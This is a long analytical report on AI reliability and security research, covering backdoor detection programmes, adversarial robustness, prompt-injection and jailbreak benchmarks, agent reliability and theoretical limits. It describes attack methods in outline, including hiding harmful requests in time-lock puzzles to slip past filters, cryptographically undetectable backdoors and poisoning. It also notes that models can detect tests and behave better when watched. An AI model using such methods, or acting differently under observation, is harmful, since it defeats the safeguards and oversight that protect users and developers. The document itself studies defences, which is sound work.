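TrojAI also shows how quickly AI can outgrow a research programme. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in the same month that IARPA announced TrojAI. TrojAI's teams could not start work on large language models until Meta released the LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, and they never covered models with more than about seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues now consider traditional detection methods obsolete for the largest language models, and write that the programme seems to be ending too soon.

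The test models and data are available to researchers everywhere, but outside involvement was lower than Reese and colleagues had hoped. An IFP essay says that TrojAI tackled "exactly the right problem" but was too small and didn't work closely with the frontier AI companies. It proposes a $250 million pilot to deal with backdoors in those companies' models. More money would have paid for tests on larger models, but it might not have helped with the failure on weaker backdoors, because that came from detectors that had learned to pass one particular test.

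### A programme that changed its goal

ARIA's Safeguarded AI had the most ambitious goal of the four programmes. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs to check what other AI agents do. The gatekeeper would provide numerical safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

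ARIA set aside £18 million of this for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need. It cancelled that part in late 2025, when applications were about to close. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. He had already thought he would probably reject every applicant. Ammann reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million into mathematical tools.

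The original plan also depended on politics. ARIA had hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade people to let powerful AI operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI progress has disproved the agency's assumption that dangerous models might not become openly available.

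The new goal is to build open-source tools that let many AI agents write software and prove it correct, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall, proven correct, to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. He cited DARPA's HACMS programme, which protected the Little Bird helicopter, as evidence that such methods work. Kathleen Fisher, who ran HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

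This was probably a good decision. ARIA avoided spending £18 million on work that would soon have been out of date, and the new goal builds on a technique that already works. But a proven firewall protects a network against hackers, and doesn't make an AI model more dependable. Safeguarded AI has therefore given up much of its original promise after less than two years, without finding out whether a gatekeeper could work. It is too early to judge the new goal, since ARIA was still inviting applications for the cybersecurity work in mid-2026.

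### Ten years of defences for image classifiers

Researchers have worked longest on adversarial robustness in image classifiers, models that say what a picture shows. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have since published a huge number of defences, most of which failed when somebody else tested them properly:

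- In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images and got past all ten.
- In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference. They broke six completely and one partly.
- In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences and got past all thirteen.

Researchers who proposed defences kept testing them against existing attacks, whereas a real attacker would study the defence and adapt. By 2020 researchers knew about this mistake and had published advice on avoiding it, but many still made it.

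One approach that has held up well is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the right answer each time. The leaderboard RobustBench measures progress by running a standard set of strong attacks on each model. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

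In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a model that got about 45% of these pictures right under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74%, and *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) reported about 75%. On ImageNet, which has larger photos and a thousand categories, the best result in *MeanSparse* was about 62%, and the attacker's changes to the photos were only half as large.

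Bartoldson and colleagues found that people get only about 90% of the attacked pictures right. An attack sometimes changes a tiny picture so much that the original answer no longer makes sense, so human performance is a fairer target than a perfect score. Seven years of work closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the 2017 model and human performance, which is good progress on a very narrow problem. A real attacker can put a sticker on a sign instead of changing every pixel slightly, and GARD was supposed to produce defences against both.

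### Prompt injection and misuse

Defences for language models have repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get help that a model's safeguards should block). Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

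The newest models do much better. A benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan measures how often an attacker can hijack a model within 15 attempts. Anthropic published the following results when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports most of them, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports the Fable 5 figure.

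| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

An attacker with one attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. Anthropic also tested the model as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to prompt injection improved again in Anthropic's next release.

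These results are excellent, but zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. Attackers can also try far more than 15 times. An attacker who reached a million assistants, with a 0.2% chance of hijacking each, would hijack about 2,000.

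An earlier Gray Swan test shows how much persistence can matter. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

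$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.047$, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, so the model probably resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried. The 2025 and 2026 tests seem to differ, so the fall from 33.6% to 2.0% doesn't measure progress. But the results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the same benchmark and show a fall of almost two-thirds.

Companies are hard to compare over time because most publish so little. VentureBeat found that, for models from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for each type of product, ranging from 0% to 78.6%. OpenAI published only benchmark scores, and Google published only improvements over its earlier models.

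In December 2025, OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both published doubts that prompt injection will ever be eliminated. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams that target people. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the Centre, says there is a good chance that the problem will never be properly fixed.

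David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore advises developers to limit the damage, as HACMS did, and to give an assistant that is reading a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger has.

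Opus 5 came out seven months later, and its results don't contradict either statement. OpenAI and David C were writing about eliminating the problem, and both expected defenders to reduce it. But a company deciding whether to use an AI assistant will care a lot about the difference between a 20% risk and a 2% risk, even if neither is zero. David C's argument is also about how current models work and isn't a mathematical proof.

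Safeguards against misuse, such as using a model to help build a weapon, have improved too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic placed around one of its models. The filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 test prompts, and the model refused only slightly more harmless requests. In a public contest soon afterwards, four people got past the filters on all eight levels.

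In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But for requests about biological weapons, the time they needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Progress isn't steady, however. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models did.

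### Are agents more reliable?

Reliability has improved much less than ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 165 general assistant tasks in GAIA, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Each model tried each task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, simulated technical faults and changed data formats.

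They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time.
- Robustness is whether it copes with faults, changed formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as charging the wrong amount, and how much harm results.

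The overall score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide rare disasters.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a lot but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better at judging their chances of success overall, and they broke fewer rules. Most models coped well with technical faults, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Consistency of results stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

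The formula for consistency of results explains part of this. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its score over $T$ tasks is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that used to fail a hard task every time and now succeeds in three runs out of five therefore drops from 1 to 0.04, even though its owner is better off. The low score is still useful to someone who wants to leave the agent unsupervised, because the agent still fails that task two times in five.

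The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each. Google researchers got similar results with a much simpler test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026), which they built from 544 questions that are easy for people. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, they averaged 86%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

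A drop like this can occur without any special weakness in the model. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time.

Greater accuracy doesn't always bring fewer false statements either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes up facts slightly more often. This is possible if the new model attempts more questions, including some that the old one would have left unanswered.

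### Looking inside models

Interpretability researchers have changed their minds several times about how to study a model's internal workings. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, and researchers long believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. A popular remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first one's activity into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept.

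In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith et al., 2025). The team had tried to detect harmful requests using the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model. A linear probe, a very simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, detected these requests almost perfectly, even when they were of an unfamiliar kind. The sparse autoencoders did worse, and the team decided to give research on them lower priority.

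TrojAI's researchers had a similar experience when they trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a backdoored model and a clean one. They couldn't find a feature that clearly belonged to the backdoor. Linear probes were much better at detecting when a backdoor was active. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, they averaged 0.998 for backdoors that acted immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for those that might act later. But the researchers had to train each probe on examples of the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have.

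Findings from late 2026 were more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job when their positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

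If this holds for the largest models, researchers could study neurons directly without training a second network. But Cammarata and Anthropic were describing a network's parts, while DeepMind was checking whether a description helps with a practical job. Even a complete description of the parts might not explain why a model fails. In the summer of 2026 ARI judged that interpretability techniques explain at best portions of a model's behaviour, and the new findings don't yet change that.

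In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are getting harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Can the tests be trusted?

All these numbers depend on the quality of the tests, which sometimes contain errors. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They found that the agents looked more accurate on those 26 tasks than on the full set, and much better at judging their own success. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident.

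Even a sound test may reveal little about how a model behaves in real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific setting of the test. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that the company is losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

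Outside evaluators often have too little time as well. The non-profit SecureBio had four business days to assess the biology skills of OpenAI's Astra model, although 20 or more are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard. Mallen still thinks tests can teach us something important. He told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

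Another problem is that a "safety" score may just measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) checked for this in three steps:

1. The researchers gave many language models a range of ordinary ability tests.
2. They combined the results into a single ability score for each model.
3. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score.

Scores on many safety tests, including well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, very closely followed models' general ability. A company could improve its scores on these tests just by building a more capable model, and then present the gain as progress on safety. Resistance to jailbreaks followed ability much less closely. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

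The predictability measure in the agent reliability study has this weakness. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, which compares an agent's stated confidence $c$ with the result $y$ (1 for success and 0 for failure). Their version is one minus the average of $(c-y)^2$, so higher is better. Suppose one agent succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence, while another succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90%. Each agent's confidence matches its success rate exactly, but the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.91 because the second is more able. Ren and his co-authors found that Brier scores follow general ability very closely.

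If greater ability automatically raises one part of the reliability score, the small overall improvement is even less impressive, which strengthens the study's main finding. Rabanser and colleagues also separately measured calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. It improved noticeably, so the gain in predictability wasn't only a side effect of greater ability.

### What targeted research improved

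The cleanest way to find out what a defence achieves is to test the same model with and without it, because any gain then can't come from a better model. VentureBeat reports that in such a test, on a public benchmark of 97 tasks, Meta's safety filters cut the success rate of prompt injection from 17.6% to 1.75%. Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks passed the same kind of test. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that such gains may shrink once attackers adapt.

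Comparing different models is less conclusive but also suggests that targeted work improves security. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as easy to hijack as GPT-5.5, so a newer model isn't automatically more secure. Anthropic doesn't consider Opus 5 more capable overall than Fable 5, yet Opus 5 resisted attacks slightly better. Anthropic's models probably did so well because of how the company trained them, though it doesn't publish enough detail for outsiders to be sure.

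The case is clearer for image classifiers, because ordinary training produces models that classify almost every CIFAR-10 picture correctly but fail on almost all of them under this kind of attack. Nearly all of the 74% accuracy under attack is therefore due to research on robustness, though bigger models and better image generators, which supplied extra training pictures, also helped. Public money contributed directly, since Bartoldson and several of his co-authors worked at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory.

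General progress in AI did more to improve the abilities that ARIA had planned to buy for £18 million. It also made agents better at finishing tasks, but hardly more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and rule-following improved because companies deliberately trained for them. If so, deliberate work might improve consistency too, but nobody has shown this yet.

Companies paid for most of the recent gains against prompt injection, which fits Kraprayoon's view that companies fix the failures customers see. Backdoors worry customers much less, because hardly anyone has seen one cause harm. The main effort against backdoors was a public programme that ended without a method for the largest models. Public money would therefore probably make more difference on backdoors than on prompt injection, but the work would also be more likely to fail.

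## Mathematical limits on reliable and secure AI

Researchers have proved that several kinds of perfect reliability and security are mathematically impossible, so no amount of research funding can achieve them. Some of these results are directly relevant to AI Forge's challenges. But every proof rests on assumptions, and engineers can often get what they need by building a system to which those assumptions don't apply.

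### How small errors add up

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with 99% accuracy on each step has less than a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task if its errors are independent.

| Steps in the task | Success rate if each step is 99% reliable | Reliability per step needed for 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.999% |

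These figures are too pessimistic for an agent that notices its mistakes. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the agent will complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* develops a model in which success on long runs depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. The paper also cites 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors. Research on error detection might therefore help more with long tasks than research that makes each step slightly more accurate.

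Many tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures a task by how long it takes a person. It suggests that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time, which gives each agent a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day would have a 50% chance of completing one day's work and a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

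Ord has since changed his mind, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), and now thinks that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Other analysts have fitted the curve

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, $s$ sets the time scale, and a $\kappa$ below 1 means that the failure rate falls. One estimate puts $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

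A failure rate that falls over the course of a task makes very high reliability harder to reach, because more of the failures come early. Suppose an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time. With a constant failure rate, it would complete nine-minute tasks 99% of the time. With a falling rate ($\kappa=0.7$), it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 85 seconds.

The measurements fit the more pessimistic curve better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the tasks models complete half the time are four to six times as long as those they complete 80% of the time. A constant failure rate would make them about three times as long, and $\kappa=0.7$ about five times. The study had too few tasks to measure success rates as high as 95% with confidence, so any task length given for 99% success is an extrapolation.

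It isn't clear that agents become less likely to fail as they work. A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate stays constant within each task, because the agents that last longest are mostly doing the easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* recommends running the same task many times to find out.

### Testing for very rare failures

If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure raises the number of tests needed to about 47,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical researchers the same rule for side effects. If none of $n$ patients has a side effect, the rate could still be as high as $3/n$.

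A company can easily run 30,000 tests on a chatbot, but aircraft controls must meet a much higher standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

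Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli of NASA use data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would make the program reliable enough, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

The exception is a system that runs slowly in use but can be run fast in tests. If a system makes one decision a day and testers can check each decision in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 1.3 years. Some AI systems might qualify, because developers can run many copies in simulation. But the simulated cases have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to know the right answer to each.

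Using several systems to check one another is less helpful than it looks. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming independence for separately written programs at such low failure rates. Independence is probably even less likely for AI models trained on much the same data.

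All these calculations assume that tests are a random sample of real use. An attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail, so 30,000 passed tests are weak evidence of security.

### False statements and the option to abstain

Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, will produce such errors even if the training text contains none.

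The proof turns the model into a judge of truth. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, and count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that often misjudges statements in this way must also often produce false ones:

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements the model misjudges. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies.

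Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern, so a model can only guess a birthday it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They build on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new.

The bound is informative only when $\delta$ is small, which it usually is after the first stage of training, but later training can increase it. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

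They blame the persistence of hallucination partly on scoring. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses gets a better score than one that admits ignorance. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and scoring it as follows:

- A correct answer earns one point.
- "I don't know" earns nothing.
- A wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points.

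With a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should abstain. The journal *Nature* published a version of this argument in May 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The proposal needs no scientific breakthrough, but the people who run the main benchmarks would have to adopt it.

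Other work from 2026 describes the drawbacks of abstaining. *Innovation* (2026) proves that, in its framework, any model that goes beyond its training data must make some things up, at a rate proportional to how far it goes. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) draws on a result from computability theory that no program can correctly determine whether every program will eventually stop running. A system that never gives a wrong answer to this question must therefore sometimes decline to answer.

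OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models can avoid hallucination by declining to answer, but that their accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. A funder can reasonably ask for a model that rarely states falsehoods, as long as the model is allowed to decline some questions.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Image classifiers that resist attack often make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this tradeoff is unavoidable for some data. In the paper's invented data, every example belongs to one of two classes and comes with one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each barely better than chance. Together the weak clues are right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each one slightly can make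 them point to the wrong class.

A classifier that is 99% accurate has to rely on the weak clues. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of cases and the classifier can be wrong in at most 1%, so when the clues conflict it must follow the weak ones at least four times out of five. An attacker can create such a conflict whenever the strong clue is right. The classifier will then usually give the wrong answer, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. A classifier that used only the strong clue would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

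Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real pictures aren't like this. In CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures that RobustBench uses, a typical attacker may change each colour value by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest test and training pictures from different categories differ by 0.22 in at least one value, so the attacker can't move a picture even a third of the way to the midpoint between categories. Yang and colleagues prove that when categories are this far apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust.

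But a classifier can exist even if no one can find it from a limited set of examples, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out. Later results show the same gap between what exists and what can be learned. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape between two classes. They prove that preparing for attacks of size $\varepsilon$ moves the best boundary by at most a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ if the boundary is smooth, or of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. Making a classifier robust to very small changes should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly.

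With limited data, however, the number of examples the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of values in each example. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the proof would require far more pictures than there are atoms in the universe. Because real pictures have a lot of structure, a good method may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Robust models may also have to be bigger. A model fits its training data smoothly if a small change in the input never changes the output much. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that, for a broad class of data, fitting the data smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters as merely fitting it, where $d$ is the number of values in each example. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, this suggests roughly 150 million parameters, which is feasible.

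None of these theorems explains why even the best CIFAR-10 models classify adversarially altered images less accurately than people do. More research could still close that gap.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A company that buys a finished AI model may be unable to find a backdoor in it, however good its tools. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this with methods from cryptography. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It then sells applicants tiny changes to their forms, such as different final digits in the loan amount, which contain a valid signature and get the loan approved.

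This method works on any model that the bank can run but not look inside. To find even one input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

For two simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank has all the weights and training data. The firm follows the agreed training method exactly but hides a key in the random numbers that training starts from. Distinguishing those numbers from ordinary random ones would mean solving a mathematical problem that experts believe no efficient program can solve.

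The result also limits what robustness tests can certify. For any training method that produces robust models, an undetectable backdoor would give a model that looks just as robust but that someone with the key could fool on every input.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to a class of deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would have very little chance of telling their backdoored models from clean ones. Their backdoor has a different effect, letting the key holder make the model treat very different inputs as almost the same. It requires the network's first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, which is not how companies build chatbots. They also report that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can find inputs that fool the model even better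 than the key holder's do.

Another 2026 result favours the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with similar examples could run the same training and learn it too. If the trigger is too complicated to learn, the model never acquires the backdoor. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

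The defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including examples of the trigger. This requirement is hard to meet because a defender may have no examples of the trigger until after an attack. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or choose the random numbers.

For AI Forge, this is more encouraging about poisoned internet data than about dishonest suppliers. A buyer who doesn't trust a supplier has to control the training instead of inspecting the trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could provide the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training. The supplier would need much more computing power, and this approach doesn't work if the supplier also designs the training. The buyer could instead add random noise to every input, which disables the backdoor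 if the buyer knows roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Companies often use a small, cheap model to block harmful requests before they reach a large one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no such filter can protect every possible model. They use a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to write but takes a set amount of computing to open:

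1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle.
2. The attacker writes an innocent-looking prompt, using the puzzle's digits to make choices that would otherwise be random, such as which of two synonyms to use.
3. The large model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.
4. The filter has too little computing time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

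Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result applies to answers whose harm is very hard to judge, such as a long business plan with a subtle flaw.

They concede that the large model in their proof may be contrived, since it has to decode and obey hidden puzzles. But they reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to matter, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. One case justifies some caution, but it doesn't show how often contrived weaknesses turn out to matter.

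Anthropic's filters stopped most jailbreaks in the company's tests. This is consistent with the theorem because the filters don't have to stop every attack on every model. The theorem also doesn't rule out filters as powerful as the model itself or methods that look inside the model, which is a good argument for funding interpretability research.

### Prompt injection and how to design around it

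*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) turns a version of David C's argument about prompt injection into a theorem. If a model represents instructions and data in the same way, no defence within that design can reduce the failure rate to zero, though training can still lower it.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes the simpler argument that an assistant can't reliably tell true claims from forged ones if it can't check them. Suppose an assistant reads a message claiming that the user's boss has approved a payment. If it has the same information whether the claim is true or forged, any fixed rule will either block some honest payments or allow some thefts. The limit disappears if the assistant can verify the claim, for example by asking the boss through a separate channel.

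*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper, a program that rewrites a prompt before the model reads it, can't make every prompt strictly safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always treats similar prompts similarly. In a series of prompts that change gradually from safe to dangerous, the wrapper leaves the safe ones alone, so it must also leave alone the prompt exactly on the border, and it can only slightly change those just beyond.

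A wrapper that abruptly blocks anything suspicious avoids this problem. For a finite set of prompts, the paper proves that a complete defence must discard information. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a filter already discards information when it replaces every dangerous prompt with the same refusal.

Designers can also assume that malicious text will sometimes fool the model, and limit the harm. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL on this principle, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025):

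1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model reads emails and web pages and extracts information from them, but can't take any actions.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden actions, such as sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email.

Malicious text can still corrupt a piece of information, but it can't add a step to the program. If the user asks the assistant to pay a plumber's invoice, a forged invoice can't make the assistant email the user's tax records to a thief, though it could supply the wrong account number. A rule that allows payments only to approved accounts would prevent that, but the user would have to approve each new plumber's account.

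CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. CaMeL doesn't refute any of the theorems, because the model that reads the emails is still as easy to fool. For many companies, a firm limit on the damage would be worth completing slightly fewer tasks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Testing can't show that a system's chance of failure is one in a billion, but a proof might. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the general approach behind ARIA's original gatekeeper plan. It has three parts:

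- A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states what must or must not happen.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For a delivery drone, the world model might cover the physics of flight and the wind, and the specification might require the drone to stay ten metres from any person. The verifier would then try to prove that the drone's software always keeps that distance.

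The main objection, which Andrew Dickson makes at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that such a proof is only as good as its description of the world. The overall risk satisfies

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{harm if the world model is adequate})+P(\text{world model is inadequate})$$

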